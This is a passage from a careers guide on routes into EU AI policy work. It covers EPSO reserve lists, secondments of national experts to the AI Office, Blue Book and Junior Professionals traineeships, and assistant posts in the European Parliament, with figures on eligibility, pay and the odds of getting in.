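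All the notices state that a place on the list gives no right to a job. Departments receive the names in alphabetical order, so the list doesn't show how candidates ranked. They invite the people whose backgrounds interest them, and a laureate whom no department picks stays on the list without a job.

If the institutions recruited only half of the 1,490 graduates, 745 people who had beaten odds of more than 100 to 1 would not get a post. An even larger share of the laureates on the AI list could be disappointed if they all want to work for the AI Office. The list will have 100 more names than the office has staff, and the office's 40 possible openings for 2027 are contract posts. Most laureates who find permanent jobs will have to find them elsewhere in the EU administration.

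Nationality can also affect the wait. It plays no part in the tests, but the Commission applies measures on geographical balance when it recruits at grades AD 5 to AD 8, which covers all the competitions described here. Italians made up 45% of applicants to the graduate competition. Poles made up 3.3% and Danes 0.6%, and the Commission's 2026 vacancy notice listed both nationalities as under-represented. If the list has a similar mix of nationalities, a Dane or a Pole will have few compatriots on it and may get an interview sooner than an Italian with the same score.

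Reports differ on how long the graduate list stays valid. Dnews' *Διαγωνισμός EPSO/AD/427/26* gives about a year, while CursDeGuvernare writes that the institutions can recruit from it over several years. Both can be right if the list is initially valid for a year and the institutions then extend it. A laureate should plan on having only the first year and contact suitable units as soon as the list comes out.

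People who already work in the institutions have an advantage at this stage. A contract agent in the AI Office who reaches the list knows which posts are about to become free, and the head of unit knows their work. An outsider can therefore benefit from taking a contract post while waiting for the results, even though selection for that post is legally separate from the competition.

### Internal competitions

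Serving staff can also try to become officials through internal competitions. In 2026, the Commission opened one with 100 places for administrators at AD 7. Revy's *2026 COM Internal Competition AD7* describes it as a general competition that also accepts eligible temporary agents. Contract agents can't enter because the CEOS limit them to AD 5 and AD 6.

The Commission also has an internal competition at AD 5, with a reasoning test that works differently from EPSO's. According to EU Training's *2026 COM Internal Competition AD5 Administrators Webcast*, candidates answer 24 questions in 36 minutes, in English, French or German, and the questions adapt to their answers. Candidates must reach at least the 60th percentile of a comparison group, which means doing better than about 60% of that group, while EPSO's reasoning tests only require half the points. People who have practised for EPSO's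 tests may need to prepare again.

These competitions have mostly come too early for the AI Office's specialists. Contract agents need three years of service, so a technologist who joined in autumn 2024 with no earlier EU job can't enter one before autumn 2027. After that, the 5% cap on successful contract agents applies. The open AI competition had no such cap and led to a higher grade, and specialists in the office with enough experience could enter it straight away.

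## Secondment from a national administration

Civil servants can work in the AI Office without sitting an EPSO test or resigning from their job at home. Their employer lends them to the Commission as seconded national experts, usually for up to four years, and keeps paying their salary. For someone in a ministry, this can be the simplest route. People outside public administration usually need special permission to be seconded. The AI Office rarely has such vacancies.

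### How vacancies reach candidates

The Commission sends its vacancies to the member states' permanent representations, which are in effect their embassies to the EU, and these pass them on at home. In July 2026, Lithuania's Permanent Representation to the EU sent a letter forwarding vacancies, *Dėl naujų darbo skelbimų persiuntimo* (2026), to 13 ministries and the country's public management agency. The letter did not go directly to any university, so a researcher in Vilnius could easily have missed it. Spain's foreign ministry and the Polish government publish vacancy notices on their websites.

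According to the European Commission's *Vacancy notice for a post of seconded national expert* (2025), candidates must follow their own administration's instructions for applying, and the Commission does not consider applications sent directly by them or their employer. The permanent representation forwards their CVs to the Commission. The Commission's personnel department then checks who is eligible, and the unit with the vacancy chooses among them. Candidates normally have two months to apply, but sometimes only one. Because they need their employer's consent, they should raise the idea with their manager before a suitable post appears.

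National officials may wait a long time for a secondment to the AI Office. In December 2025, the European Commission (2025) listed 31 secondment vacancies, one of them in the office. The Commission's lists for February, March and May 2026 included none there, and neither did the July list that Lithuania forwarded. The five lists have 160 entries, including some repeats.

The one AI Office post was in unit A.4, which promotes AI and coordinates innovation policy. The expert would help carry out a strategy to get more companies and public bodies to use AI, and would also prepare meetings of the AI Board and oversee a few EU-funded projects. The European Commission had already advertised the post with a deadline of 25 November 2025, so it probably failed to fill it the first time.

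The DG CONNECT units that enforce the Digital Services Act appeared in all five lists. A civil servant who wants experience investigating technology companies will find more openings in those units.

The AI Office has also recruited experts in larger batches, with 20 places in July 2024. The European Commission's *Vacancy notice for a post of seconded national expert* (2024), apparently from that round, was for a digital policy specialist in unit A.2. The expert would help write guidelines and secondary legislation, and could join the case teams that investigate possible breaches of the AI Act. A governance specialist without a law or computing degree could do this job.

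### Who can be a seconded expert

The European Commission's *Commission Decision of 12.11.2008 laying down rules on the secondment* (2008), amended in 2010, still governs these posts. An expert must meet four personal conditions by the day the secondment starts:

- at least three years' experience in work at the level of an EU administrator
- at least 12 months with the current employer, on a permanent or fixed-term contract
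- citizenship of an EU member state, of a country in the European Free Trade Association (EFTA), or of a candidate country that is negotiating accession and has a secondment agreement with the Commission
- the same knowledge of two EU languages as EU staff need, although experts from outside the EU need only one

EFTA consists of Iceland, Liechtenstein, Norway and Switzerland. The Commission can waive the nationality condition, but a vacancy can also have narrower conditions than the general rule, and most are open only to member states.

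The employer must normally be a national, regional or local administration, or an intergovernmental organisation. Ministries, parliamentary services, courts and central banks all count. The head of the Commission's personnel department can approve two other kinds of employer case by case, if the Commission needs the person's expertise:

- an independent university or research organisation that does not aim to distribute profits
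- a body that is in effect part of the public sector, which means that a law or regulation created it, most of its money is public, and less than half of its activity competes with other organisations on a market

Only the commissioner responsible for personnel can make an exception for any other employer.

A civil servant at a national AI authority has the strongest case of the three kinds of candidate most likely to consider this route. If the authority is part of a ministry, its staff qualify in the ordinary way. If it is a separate agency, the Commission's notices suggest it needs approval as a public sector body. Most such authorities should get approval, since they are established by law and have no competitors, but one funded mainly by company fees might have to explain its funding. Many of these authorities are new, so the 12-month rule is important. Someone who joined in March 2026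 could apply that autumn for a secondment starting in April 2027.

Even if a researcher at a public university meets every personal condition, the university must be approved as an employer. It must also keep employing and paying the researcher throughout the secondment, which is difficult if they are on a short contract. A postdoctoral researcher with ten months of funding left can't take a two-year secondment unless the university extends the contract. A permanent lecturer doesn't have that problem, though the department has to find someone to do the teaching. The Commission would also have to waive the nationality condition for a British researcher.

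An employee of a think tank has a much weaker case, and a contract agent post is a more realistic aim. Most think tanks would fail the public sector test because no law created them. A non-profit institute that publishes research might pass as an independent research organisation, but money from AI companies would count against it because the Commission introduced the employer rules to keep private interests out. Even a sympathetic unit in the AI Office could not settle whether the employer qualifies, since the permanent representation has to forward the application and supply the facts about the employer.

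### Length and allowances

The initial secondment lasts between six months and two years. The Commission can extend it to a total of four years or, in exceptional cases, a maximum of six.

Anyone who has spent four years or more on secondment must wait six years before another. People who leave earlier can come back sooner, but only for what remains of the four years. An expert who spent 18 months in the AI Office, for example, could return for two and a half years, with the same possibility of an exceptional extension.

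Most experts receive a daily allowance from the Commission on top of their home salary, and a monthly allowance that depends on how far they have moved. The European Commission's *Adjustment allowances / adaptation indemnités* (2025) sets the daily rate at €180.65 from January 2026. Experts receive it every day, including weekends and holidays, which adds up to about €5,420 in a 30-day month.

| Distance from home workplace to Brussels | Monthly allowance | Total for a 30-day month |
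|---|---|---|
| Up to 150 km | €0 | €5,420 |
| Over 150 km | €116 | €5,536 |
| Over 300 km | €206 | €5,626 |
| Over 500 km | €335 | €5,755 |
| Over 800 km | €542 | €5,961 |
| Over 1,300 km | €852 | €6,271 |
| Over 2,000 km | €1,019 | €6,439 |

An official from Helsinki, about 1,650 km away, would get around €76,000 a year on top of a Finnish salary. The Commission deducts any similar allowance the expert receives from elsewhere, unless the employer gives a good reason not to.

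The two allowances follow the same conditions as the expatriation allowance for EU officials, which is meant for people who have moved to the country where they work. A Belgian civil servant who already lives in Brussels would normally receive neither. About a quarter of the 160 entries were "cost-free" posts, for which the Commission pays only expenses such as work trips, though the AI Office post was not one of them. An expert in a cost-free post has to live in Brussels on a home salary, which may be hard for someone from a lower-paid administration unless the employer adds to it.

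Junior civil servants can do a shorter version, called professional training, which lasts three to five months and normally starts in March or October. They do not need three years' experience or 12 months with their employer, but the training is always cost-free. University staff cannot use this route because the exception for their employers does not cover professional training.

### A Norwegian in the AI Office

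Norway's Ministry of Digitalisation and Governance seconded Alex Moltzau to unit A.2 of the AI Office. He joined on the day the office opened, according to *Policy Fellowship for Alex Moltzau*, a profile from Cambridge University's Centre for Science and Policy, which connects officials with academics. He had previously worked on AI policy and international partnerships at a Norwegian research consortium.

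Moltzau led the unit's work on regulatory sandboxes and coordinated the AI Board's group on them. Because national authorities run the sandboxes, it helps if their coordinator knows how a national administration works. He also gathered signatories for the AI Pact, in which organisations promise to apply parts of the AI Act early. According to the Centre for Science and Policy's *Alex Moltzau*, he helped write implementing acts, the detailed rules that the Commission adopts under the Act. He then returned to Norway to set up the government's AI unit, where he works on national computing capacity.

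Both sides seem to have gained from this. The AI Office had an experienced person from its first day, and Norway got back someone who had helped write rules it expects to apply. Still, this is only one successful case, and the profiles describing it probably rely on his own account. His work also had little to do with evaluating frontier models.

Another Norwegian would struggle to follow him through the ordinary vacancies, because only three of the 160 entries were open to Norwegians and none of those was in the AI Office. But EFTA notes that its member states also send experts under bilateral arrangements, which their missions in Brussels handle. A Norwegian civil servant should therefore ask Norway's mission in Brussels what it can arrange, as well as watching for notices.

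### Restricted tasks and divided loyalty

Moltzau could lead a piece of work, but he could not have headed the unit. Under the 2008 decision, seconded experts assist officials and temporary agents and may not work as middle or senior managers, even as stand-ins. They normally attend outside meetings in a delegation led by an official or temporary agent, or alone as observers. Their director-general can let them speak for the Commission at a particular meeting, with written instructions on what position to take, but they can never negotiate or make commitments alone. The Commission must also approve their results and sign any official document.

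These limits matter less for someone who drafts guidelines or analyses evidence than for someone who wants to run an investigation. A seconded expert can do much of the work on a case against a model developer, but an official has to take responsibility for it.

Seconded experts work for an EU institution while their national administration pays them, which can create conflicts of interest. They must act only in the EU's interest and may not take instructions from any government. Before the secondment starts, they and their employer must confirm in writing that they know of no conflict with the planned duties, and they must report any that arises later.

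Seconded experts' home administration still decides on their promotion and next job. It can recall them with three months' notice, or immediately if its essential interests require it. If an expert's ministry has subsidised a model developer that the AI Office is investigating, the expert can tell which result the ministry would prefer without being instructed. The conflict check should keep that expert off the case, but it is less useful for work on general guidelines, where every government has preferences and the link to one company is weaker.

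The same ties are also why the Commission wants these experts. National authorities enforce much of the AI Act, and someone who has worked in one can tell the AI Office which rules will be hard to apply. It is probably sensible to use seconded experts widely for coordination and guidance, but more cautiously in cases against individual companies.

### An opening at the Fundamental Rights Agency

EU agencies have their own secondment rules, which can be less demanding for researchers. In 2026 the EU Agency for Fundamental Rights in Vienna was looking for an expert on data, AI and digitalisation. Its call, *Seconded National Expert* (2026), closed on 21 September after the agency extended the deadline. The secondment was for one year, and successful candidates would go on a reserve list.

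The expert would help plan and supervise research on how AI affects fundamental rights, write reports for readers without a technical background, and present the findings. The job suits someone who studies discrimination, privacy or the use of AI by public authorities, but offers little to a specialist in catastrophic risk.

The agency routinely accepted public universities and public research organisations as employers, whereas the Commission accepts them only by exception. The agency ruled out private institutions, so the think tank employee would again have trouble qualifying. Candidates could be citizens of an EU or EFTA state or of a country negotiating accession.

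The selection criteria favoured academics too. Candidates needed a degree in computing or AI, or one in law or social science with a large component of either. They also needed three years' relevant experience, knowledge of EU digital law, and published work on AI or other new technologies. A doctoral thesis counted as published work, but a master's thesis did not. The agency would reject anyone who scored zero on any essential criterion, so a good engineer who had never published would have failed, and so could a civil servant who had drafted AI policy for years without publishing under their own name.

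### When secondment is worth it

For a civil servant who wants to stay in their national administration long term, secondment carries less risk than a contract post. The expert keeps a salary, pension rights and a job to return to, and avoids an open competition. They still go through a selection, but compete only with people whose administrations have put them forward. The Commission does not publish the number of applicants, so nobody can calculate the success rate. For AI specialists, the shortage of suitable posts is probably a bigger obstacle than the competition for each one.

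Getting the employer's consent can also be difficult. A small AI authority with two people who understand model evaluation may refuse to lend one of them to Brussels, especially since it has to keep paying that person's salary. Candidates can make a better case by explaining what they would bring back, such as knowledge of how the AI Office runs investigations that the authority may later have to join.

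Secondment is a poor choice for anyone who mainly wants a permanent EU career. The Commission has no duty to hire seconded experts afterwards, however well they do. They are not EU staff, so a secondment alone does not let them enter internal competitions. They can apply for contract and temporary posts like anyone else, and their colleagues will know their work. An expert who hopes to stay should enter any suitable open competition early in the secondment, because the results can take more than two years.

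## Traineeships in the Commission

Recent graduates usually have no employer who could second them and too little experience for the specialist competitions. Their most common first step is the Blue Book traineeship, five months of paid work in a Commission department or another participating EU body. About one in 18 applications succeeds, and most trainees have to leave afterwards. The AI Office had apparently taken no Blue Book trainees by August 2026, so the traineeship offers a way into the Commission but not directly into its AI safety work.

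### From application to offer

The Commission runs two traineeship sessions a year, one from March to July and the other from October to February. Applications for the October session open in February, and applications for the March session open in July or August of the previous year, according to the European Commission's *Process overview*. Applications for the March 2027 session closed on 4 September 2026.

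1. The candidate fills in an online form and uploads a single PDF with proof of every degree, job and language level on it.
2. The Traineeships Office, which runs the programme, scores the form on academic background, languages, and other skills and experience.
3. It ranks EU candidates against others of their own nationality, using the same guiding rates that the Commission applies to its staff. Non-EU candidates share a single quota.
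4. A committee checks the documents of the best-placed candidates. Those who pass enter a database called the Virtual Blue Book.
5. Candidates in the database apply for up to three posts, one in each of three rounds, with a cover letter for each.
6. Units choose whom they want, sometimes after an informal interview, and the Traineeships Office sends the offer.

For the March 2027 session, the office planned steps 2 to 4 for September and October 2026 and the remaining steps for November and December, according to EfVET's *European Commission opens Blue Book traineeships to VET graduates*, a report on a webinar with a Commission official. Software does the scoring without using AI.

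The office has not published how it weights the criteria for university graduates. For a new strand open to people with vocational qualifications, education counts for 45%, and languages and work experience for 20% each. *EAs interested in EU policy*, a 2023 EA Forum guide by a Commission employee, gives a second-hand estimate that education made up about half the points for graduates. A master's degree reportedly helped, as did studying a field that few applicants come from, such as science or engineering. If that still holds, a master's in machine learning earns more points than one in politics.

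*Getting into the European Commission through the Blue Book*, an August 2026 EA Forum post by two people who had won places, warns that the office rejects even good applications if the dates on the form don't match the documents. Candidates must also prove every language level they claim, except in their mother tongue. Someone who learned good Spanish from friends would need to take an exam to earn any points for it.

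### The odds

The programme receives around 36,000 applications a year for nearly 2,000 places, according to the European Commission's *Commission adopts new inclusive traineeship rules* (2026). About 5.5% of applicants therefore succeed. If the numbers are split evenly between the two sessions, about 18,000 people apply each time, 3,000 enter the database and 1,000 get a place. This means that about one in six applicants reaches the database, and a third of those get a place.

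Other counts are lower. *Getting into the European Commission through the Blue Book* gives about 10,000 applicants for 941 places in the latest session, but describes its inside knowledge as "informed rumours". *How has the Blue Book Traineeship programme evolved* (Trindade Pereira, 2025) uses data that the Commission released on request, in which the busiest year since 2020 was 2021, with just over 19,000 applications. Either applications have risen steeply since then or the Commission's newer figure includes people whom the older one left out, such as non-EU applicants. The newer figure is safer to plan with.

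The chances also depend on nationality. *EAs interested in EU policy* reports that between 2019 and 2022, an average of 31.6% of Estonian applicants became trainees, compared with 18.3% of Poles, 12.3% of Germans and 5.9% of Italians. These rates will have fallen if the number of applicants has grown, but the order has probably changed little, since Italians still apply in the largest numbers.

### Eligibility and the grant

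New rules apply from the March 2027 session. Under the European Commission's *Commission Decision of 16 July 2026* (2026), a university graduate must meet these conditions:

- They must be at least 18 when the traineeship starts. There is no upper age limit.
- They must have a degree of at least three years, awarded before the application deadline. Final-year students cannot apply, as they could in the AD 5 competition.
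- They need C1 in English, French or German, and EU citizens also need B2 in another EU language.
- They must not have worked in any EU institution, body or agency for more than six weeks in total.

The six-week limit covers unpaid work, jobs with members of the European Parliament and earlier traineeships. A traineeship in the Parliament would therefore normally rule out a later one in the Commission, and nobody can do the Blue Book traineeship twice. Unsuccessful applicants can reapply as often as they like.

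The July 2026 decision also changes who can apply from outside the EU. It admits citizens of candidate countries that have a pre-accession strategy, such as Serbia. A department that wants a trainee from any other non-EU country needs prior agreement from the Commission's personnel department, which gives it only in exceptional and justified cases. The prospects of British and American citizens now look much worse than under the old rules, which let them compete for the shared non-EU places and still covered the October 2026 session.

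Some of the guidance is out of date. The European Commission's *Programme essentials* page still refers to "a limited number of places" for non-EU nationals without distinguishing between countries. A British candidate should ask the Traineeships Office before spending days on the form.

The office's pages do not give the number of non-EU places. From 2019 to 2022, sessions averaged 839 trainees, of whom 33, or about 4%, were non-EU citizens. The two successful candidates put the current quota at 40-something, which would be 4% or 5%. They also list the departments open to non-EU trainees, and DG CONNECT is not among them. A Serbian interested in AI could apply to DG DIGIT, the Commission's IT department, or to the European Data Protection Supervisor.

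Trainees receive €1,538.16 a month. The new rules fix the grant at 25% of the lowest basic salary of an AD 5 official and, if the budget permits, add a travel allowance. Trainees may also receive 5% of the grant, about €77 a month, towards meals and public transport. Rooms in Brussels mostly cost €750 to €1,000 a month, according to *Getting into the European Commission through the Blue Book*, so the grant leaves roughly €540 to €790 for everything else. That is manageable for a single person without debts, but hard for someone who has to keep paying rent at home.

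### Trying to reach the AI Safety unit

Candidates apply to the programme as a whole and can't name a unit until they are in the database. They then see which units are offering a post, and unit A.3, AI Safety, may not be one of them. The Traineeships Office decides how many places each department gets, and there are not enough for every unit. *Getting into the European Commission through the Blue Book* reports that DG CONNECT has had 20 to 26 places per session and that the AI Office had not yet had any trainees. The AI Office could offer a post in a later session, particularly now that it has investigations to run, but candidates can't count on it.

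Before the list of posts appears, an interested candidate can write to the head of unit A.3 to ask whether the unit expects to take anyone. If a post appears, the candidate should apply for it in the first round. According to the European Commission's *Phase 1* page, units can choose someone without waiting for the later rounds, and a post disappears from the portal once it has reached its maximum number of applications. Using the first round on a safer post is also risky because candidates get only one offer per session. If the safer unit chooses them, they must accept or leave the process.

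Only a written offer from the Traineeships Office confirms a traineeship. Even after a friendly call from its head, a unit may choose someone else, and it doesn't have to explain its decision or even reply.

Most posts attract few applicants. The median post had one or two applications after the first round and three or four after the third, according to the same two trainees. They recommend checking application numbers shortly before each deadline and choosing a less popular post in the last round. Reasonable second choices for someone who cares about AI would be the DG CONNECT units that enforce the Digital Services Act or DG DIGIT, which has had eight to ten places per session. The Joint Research Centre runs its own scientific traineeships.

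EU candidates without an offer after three rounds can still get one. Units with unfilled posts can search the database and contact people who never applied to them, and candidates can write to those units themselves. Selection ends with the third round for non-EU candidates.

### How many trainees stay

There seems to be no public official figure for how many trainees stay on. In the comments on *More EAs should consider working for the EU*, a member of staff estimated in 2026 that 10% to 20% of each intake remain. *EAs interested in EU policy*, a 2023 guide, gave a range of 5% to 20%. Both figures are impressions from people who stayed. In an informal poll reported in the guide, more than 80% of one intake wanted to stay, so most of those who leave would probably have preferred to remain.

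The same member of staff guessed, with "low confidence", that more than 70% of Commission staff under 30 had started as Blue Book trainees. This is compatible with the first estimate because the two percentages describe different groups, and the programme is so large that even a small fraction of its trainees can fill most of the junior jobs. For example, if 300 of the 2,000 trainees in a year stay on and the Commission hires another 100 young people by other routes, 75% of its young recruits are former trainees, even though 85% of the trainees have left.

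The lower figure is the better basis for a candidate's plans. Many young officials in Brussels will say they got in through the traineeship, but asking only them makes the route look more reliable than it is, because it misses the trainees who had to leave.

If 5.5% of applicants get a traineeship and 10% to 20% of those trainees stay, between 0.55% and 1.1% of applicants end up with a job. The chance of reaching the reserve list in the 2026 graduate competition was in the same range, at 0.85%. The traineeship usually leads only to a temporary contract, but candidates can apply for both the traineeship and the competition, so there is little reason to choose between them.

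Whether a trainee can stay on depends heavily on the unit, which needs a budget for another person. The trainee also normally has to be invited to the CAST test and pass it. Some departments invite all their trainees, while others invite only those they are considering for a vacancy. Executive agencies, which manage EU funding programmes, can't invite anyone, according to *Getting into the European Commission through the Blue Book*. A candidate with a choice of posts should ask current trainees whom their department invites.

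The staff member who made the 2026 estimates also thought that trainees with a background in law, economics or a technical field found it easier to stay than political scientists did, and that a year or two of previous work experience helped.

### The Junior Professionals Programme

The Junior Professionals Programme (JPP) offers a small number of trainees a better contract and a quicker route to a permanent post. According to the European Commission's *Are all Blue Book trainees eligible to the Commission Junior Professionals Programme*, applicants may have at most three years' professional experience and must be working in a Commission department or an executive agency when the call closes. A trainee placed in another body, such as the European Data Protection Supervisor, would not qualify.

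In 2023, about 1,000 people applied for 25 places, according to *EAs interested in EU policy*. About half passed a multiple-choice test. Each department then put forward some of its own candidates for a final interview, so a trainee's reputation in the department mattered as well as the test score. The interview included a presentation on a randomly chosen EU policy.

*Selection of Junior Professionals*, a summary of an early intake, describes a two-year programme for 31 people with an average age of 26.8. They spent the first year in training and on two six-month postings to other departments, then returned to their own for the second year. Nearly all were to receive temporary agent contracts. A junior professional from DG CONNECT would spend only half the programme there, which is a drawback for someone who already knows they want to work on AI.

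The programme does not guarantee a job after the two years. To become officials, participants must pass an internal competition, and their contract helps them qualify for it. The Commission's 2024 internal competition at AD 5 had 150 places and required 12 months' experience at administrator level or equivalent, according to EU Training's *Comparison of 2024 COM internal competitions*. The 2026 competition also accepted temporary agents at administrator level, according to EU Training's *2026 COM internal competition AD5 applications open*. If the experience rule stays the same, a junior professional can enter in the second year. A contract agent hired on the same day has to wait three years and is then subject to the 5% cap.

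The Junior Professionals Programme was still running in December 2024, when the Commission's personnel department advertised a post to work on it (European Commission, *HRM Officer*, 2024). Trainees lose their eligibility when their traineeship ends, so they should find out in their first week when the next call for applications closes.

### A new graduate and a specialist with three years' experience

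For a new graduate with a master's degree and no job offer, the traineeship is clearly worth applying for. The form takes a few days, five months on the grant is a modest sacrifice, and the JPP remains open to them. They can do the traineeship only once, so the main question is when. A graduate who has an offer from an AI governance organisation should probably take it and apply to the Blue Book a year or so later. They would then be more useful to a unit that has money for a contract, and still under the JPP's limit. They would not be unusually old, since only about 5% of trainees are under 25 and around 30% are 30 or over, according to *EAs interested in EU policy*.

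Someone who has worked in AI governance for three years has much less to gain from a traineeship. They would give up a salary for the grant and have an 80% to 90% chance of having to leave after five months. The traineeship would probably also take them over the JPP's three-year limit before they could apply. If they have a technical or legal background, they can apply directly for contract posts in the AI Office. One commenter on *More EAs should consider working for the EU* similarly found the traineeship good for early exploration but unattractive after some experience.

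The staff member who replied to that comment disagreed, pointing out that the traineeship is often the only way to hear about unadvertised vacancies. This argument is strongest for policy researchers without a technical or legal degree, because the AI Office's 2026 call had no policy officer profile. Such a researcher might reasonably take the risk if they can afford to live on the grant for five months.

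Applicants should first check that they can continue their other work. Trainees need approval for any outside activity, even unpaid, and must give 30 days' notice before publishing anything about the EU's work. The Commission can object to publication, which could be awkward for someone with a paper on the AI Act under review.

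## Jobs with members and political groups of the European Parliament

Policy researchers without a technical or law degree find few openings in the AI Office, but they may do better in the European Parliament. Its 720 members choose their own assistants, and its political groups, which are made up of like-minded national parties, choose their own advisers. Neither job requires an open competition, and people in both helped write the AI Act. However, assistants can lose their jobs if their member loses an election, resigns or stops trusting them.

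### Who hires for which job

| Job | Who chooses | Contract | Open competition? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Accredited assistant | One or more members | Fixed-term EU contract with the Parliament | No |
| Local assistant | One or more members | Employment contract with the member under national law | No |
| Political group adviser | The group | Usually a temporary agent contract | No |
| Committee secretariat official | The Parliament's administration | Permanent appointment | Yes |
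| Research service analyst | The Parliament's administration | Permanent appointment, or a temporary or contract agent post | Only for a permanent appointment |
| Schuman trainee | The Parliament's administration | Five-month traineeship | No |

According to the European Parliament, accredited assistants work on its premises, while local assistants work in the country that elected the member. The EU's citizenship rule does not cover local assistants. A British citizen, who can work in Ireland without a permit, could therefore assist an Irish member there, though far from the negotiations in Brussels.

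Group advisers follow a committee or subject for all the members of their group. *EAs interested in EU policy* argues that these advisers can strongly influence the party line on issues that are not yet politicised. Many technical questions about frontier models fit that description. Groups also recruit support staff. The centre-right EPP Group's *Parliamentary Work Assistant* vacancy, which closed in September 2026, was for a contract agent in function group II, and the work involved filing, formatting checks and statistics. A job title may not show that a post is a support role, so it helps AI specialists to check the grade too.

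Committee officials and research analysts are politically neutral. The officials organise a committee's work and advise on procedure, while the analysts write briefings and studies. The research service has more than 300 staff in 25 units, according to the European Parliament.

These jobs are hard to get from outside. Four new departments have supported the committees since January 2025, and their posts grew by 15% between 2024 and 2026, according to the European Parliament's *Estimates of revenue and expenditure for the financial year 2027* (2026). But the Parliament moved those posts from elsewhere in its administration, and 2027 is the fourth year in a row for which it has requested no additional posts. Its own competitions take more than a year on average from the notice to the final interview, according to the European Parliament's *Discharge 2024* (2026), a resolution on its spending.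 Four of the competitions it organised in 2024 were for particular nationalities.

An academic who wants to advise the committees may find it easier to write a study for them. The new departments' budget for outside expertise is due to rise from €3.2 million in 2024 to €7.7 million in 2027.

### The accredited assistant's contract

The Conditions of Employment of Other Servants (CEOS), as published on EUR-Lex, allow members to consider political affinity when choosing accredited assistants, which recruiters for ordinary EU posts may not do. A member can therefore lawfully choose a party colleague over someone who knows far more about AI.

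The formal requirements are low. Candidates need a post-secondary diploma, or a school qualification that gives access to higher education plus three years' relevant experience. Only grades 14 to 19 require a university degree or equivalent professional experience. The member indicates the grade, within the Parliament's rules.

Basic full-time pay for assistants runs from €2,377 a month at grade 1 to €10,949 at grade 19, on the scale that took effect in July 2025. Parliament pays them from its budget for parliamentary assistance, which also covers local staff and service providers. The Council of the European Union (2025) put this budget at €273.7 million for 2026, an average of about €380,000 per member. A specialist at grade 14 earns €7,308 a month, about as much as three assistants at grade 1, so a member who hires a specialist may be unable to hire another assistant.

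The member sets the assistant's working hours, which normally may not exceed 42 a week. Assistants may have to work overtime in an emergency or when the workload is exceptional, and the Parliament doesn't pay for it.

Assistants' contracts normally end with the parliamentary term, and the Parliament can extend them no more than twice within it. They end sooner if an assistant works for only one member and that member leaves. Suppose an assistant at grade 8, earning €4,499 a month, has a contract until July 2029 and the member resigns on 28 May 2027. The job ends on 31 May. The assistant receives a third of the basic salary for the rest of the contract, up to three months' salary, which here is about €13,500. In April 2026, the Parliament asked its administration to look into a notice period for such departures.

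Members share assistants often enough that the Parliament's public list has a separate category for them. Four members of the Green group, including Bas Eickhout and Kim van Sparrentak, share one. Shared assistants have more job security because one member's departure doesn't automatically end their contract.

A member can also ask the Parliament to dismiss an assistant for loss of trust, without having to show misconduct, but the CEOS require a conciliation procedure first. Notice is at least one month per year of service, with a minimum of one month and a maximum of three. In one case on BAILII, a free database of court judgments, the member began by sending the Parliament a dismissal request. The head of the recruitment unit then forwarded it to the assistant and invited her to an interview.

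Assistants have some legal protection. According to the European Ombudsman, who investigates complaints about EU bodies, a court annulled one dismissal because the Parliament had not heard the assistant before deciding. In September 2024, the General Court ruled against the Parliament for failing to protect an assistant who had reported harassment and financial irregularities involving a member, according to Agence Europe's *General Court of European Union rules against Parliament*. By then, he had lost the job. The Parliament had moved him to another member, then relieved him of his duties, and had not renewed his contract.

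Assistants who lose their jobs can claim an EU unemployment allowance if they have served at least six months, live in a member state and register there as jobseekers. Those who resign do not qualify. The allowance starts at 60% of basic salary and lasts for at most a third of the time served.

### What the election calendar means in 2026 and 2027

The Parliament hires most assistants just after an election. It had recruited 1,339 by the new Parliament's first session in July 2024, and 2,024 had contracts by the end of the year. About 800 left that year, so newcomers had many openings but competed with experienced assistants who needed new jobs.

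The next European election is in June 2029. Until then, most vacancies will arise one at a time, when an assistant leaves or a new member replaces one who has left. Some members leave for national politics, and a few could do so in 2027, when France is due to hold a presidential election and Poland a parliamentary one. Their replacements will need staff at short notice.

In January 2027, halfway through its term, the Parliament will choose its vice-presidents and reshuffle its committees. Vice-presidents have extra assistants for that role, whom the Parliament employs as temporary agents, and some of these jobs may go to new people. An assistant who joins an office to work on AI may find after the reshuffle that the member has moved to an unrelated committee, such as fisheries, so candidates should ask about the member's plans.

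Someone who starts in January 2027 can expect at most about two and a half years in the job before the term ends, unless the member is re-elected and keeps them on. They should start looking for their next job by the end of 2028, before hundreds of colleagues do the same.

### What an assistant does on an AI file

When the Commission proposes a law, the committee in charge appoints a rapporteur, the member who leads the Parliament's work on it. The other groups each name a shadow rapporteur to negotiate for them. An assistant to one of these members studies the proposal, meets companies, campaigners and researchers, and turns the member's aims into amendments. If the member wants stricter testing of frontier models, the amendment has to specify which models it covers, who tests them and what happens when one fails. A background in AI safety is most useful at this stage.

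Much of the bargaining happens before the members meet. Assistants and group advisers go through the amendments together, agree on wording where the groups are close, and leave the political disputes to the rapporteur and shadow rapporteurs. The assistant then briefs the member on what each proposed compromise would change in practice and which concessions the other groups might accept. Once the Parliament has a position, the same people help negotiate the final text with the Council and the Commission in three-way talks called trilogues.

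After a law is adopted, assistants follow its implementation. They read draft guidelines, prepare hearings and write questions to the Commission, for example about staffing at the AI Office. The answers can be slow. Parliament complained that the Commission answered only a limited proportion of questions on time in 2024, and that one answer took 475 days.

Few assistants get to do this work on AI. The internal market and civil liberties committees led the Parliament's work on the AI Act. The Parliament now has eight political groups, so the same arrangement today would involve about 16 negotiating members. If each had one assistant on the file, about 16 of the roughly 2,000 assistants would work on it, in addition to the group advisers.

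### Two careers from the AI Act

Laura Caroli was an assistant to Brando Benifei, one of the two members who steered the AI Act through the Parliament, and she negotiated the text for him at the technical level. She then moved to the Center for Strategic and International Studies, a think tank in Washington, to work on AI policy.

Kai Zenner is head of office to Axel Voss, a German Christian Democrat who worked on the AI Act, and he stayed with Voss after the 2024 election. Zenner published negotiating documents and his own commentary on a personal website, which made his work known to many people outside the Parliament who followed the Act.

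Both worked for members who played prominent roles in the negotiations, and people hear about them because they did well. An equally capable assistant whose member sat on the agriculture committee would have had little chance of building a similar career. The choice of member therefore matters at least as much as the job title.

### How to find a job, and where it leads

*EAs interested in EU policy* says that party membership is often crucial for getting these jobs or even hearing about them, though many members and parties also hire people from outside. The guide recommends sending a CV to members who work on the relevant files and inviting their assistants for coffee. The Parliament publicly lists each member's assistants, so candidates can see whom to contact. Some offices advertise on EU job sites, and the Socialists and Democrats group has had an online form for people who want to work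 for it.

The CEOS require only two EU languages, but a member's staff also follow the news at home, answer voters and deal with the national party. A Finnish member will probably want at least one assistant who speaks Finnish. Most members have only two or three assistants, one of whom also handles communications, so they have little room for someone who speaks only English and works only on AI. Candidates will usually have the best chance with members from their own country, which means 15 offices for a Finn and 96 for a German.

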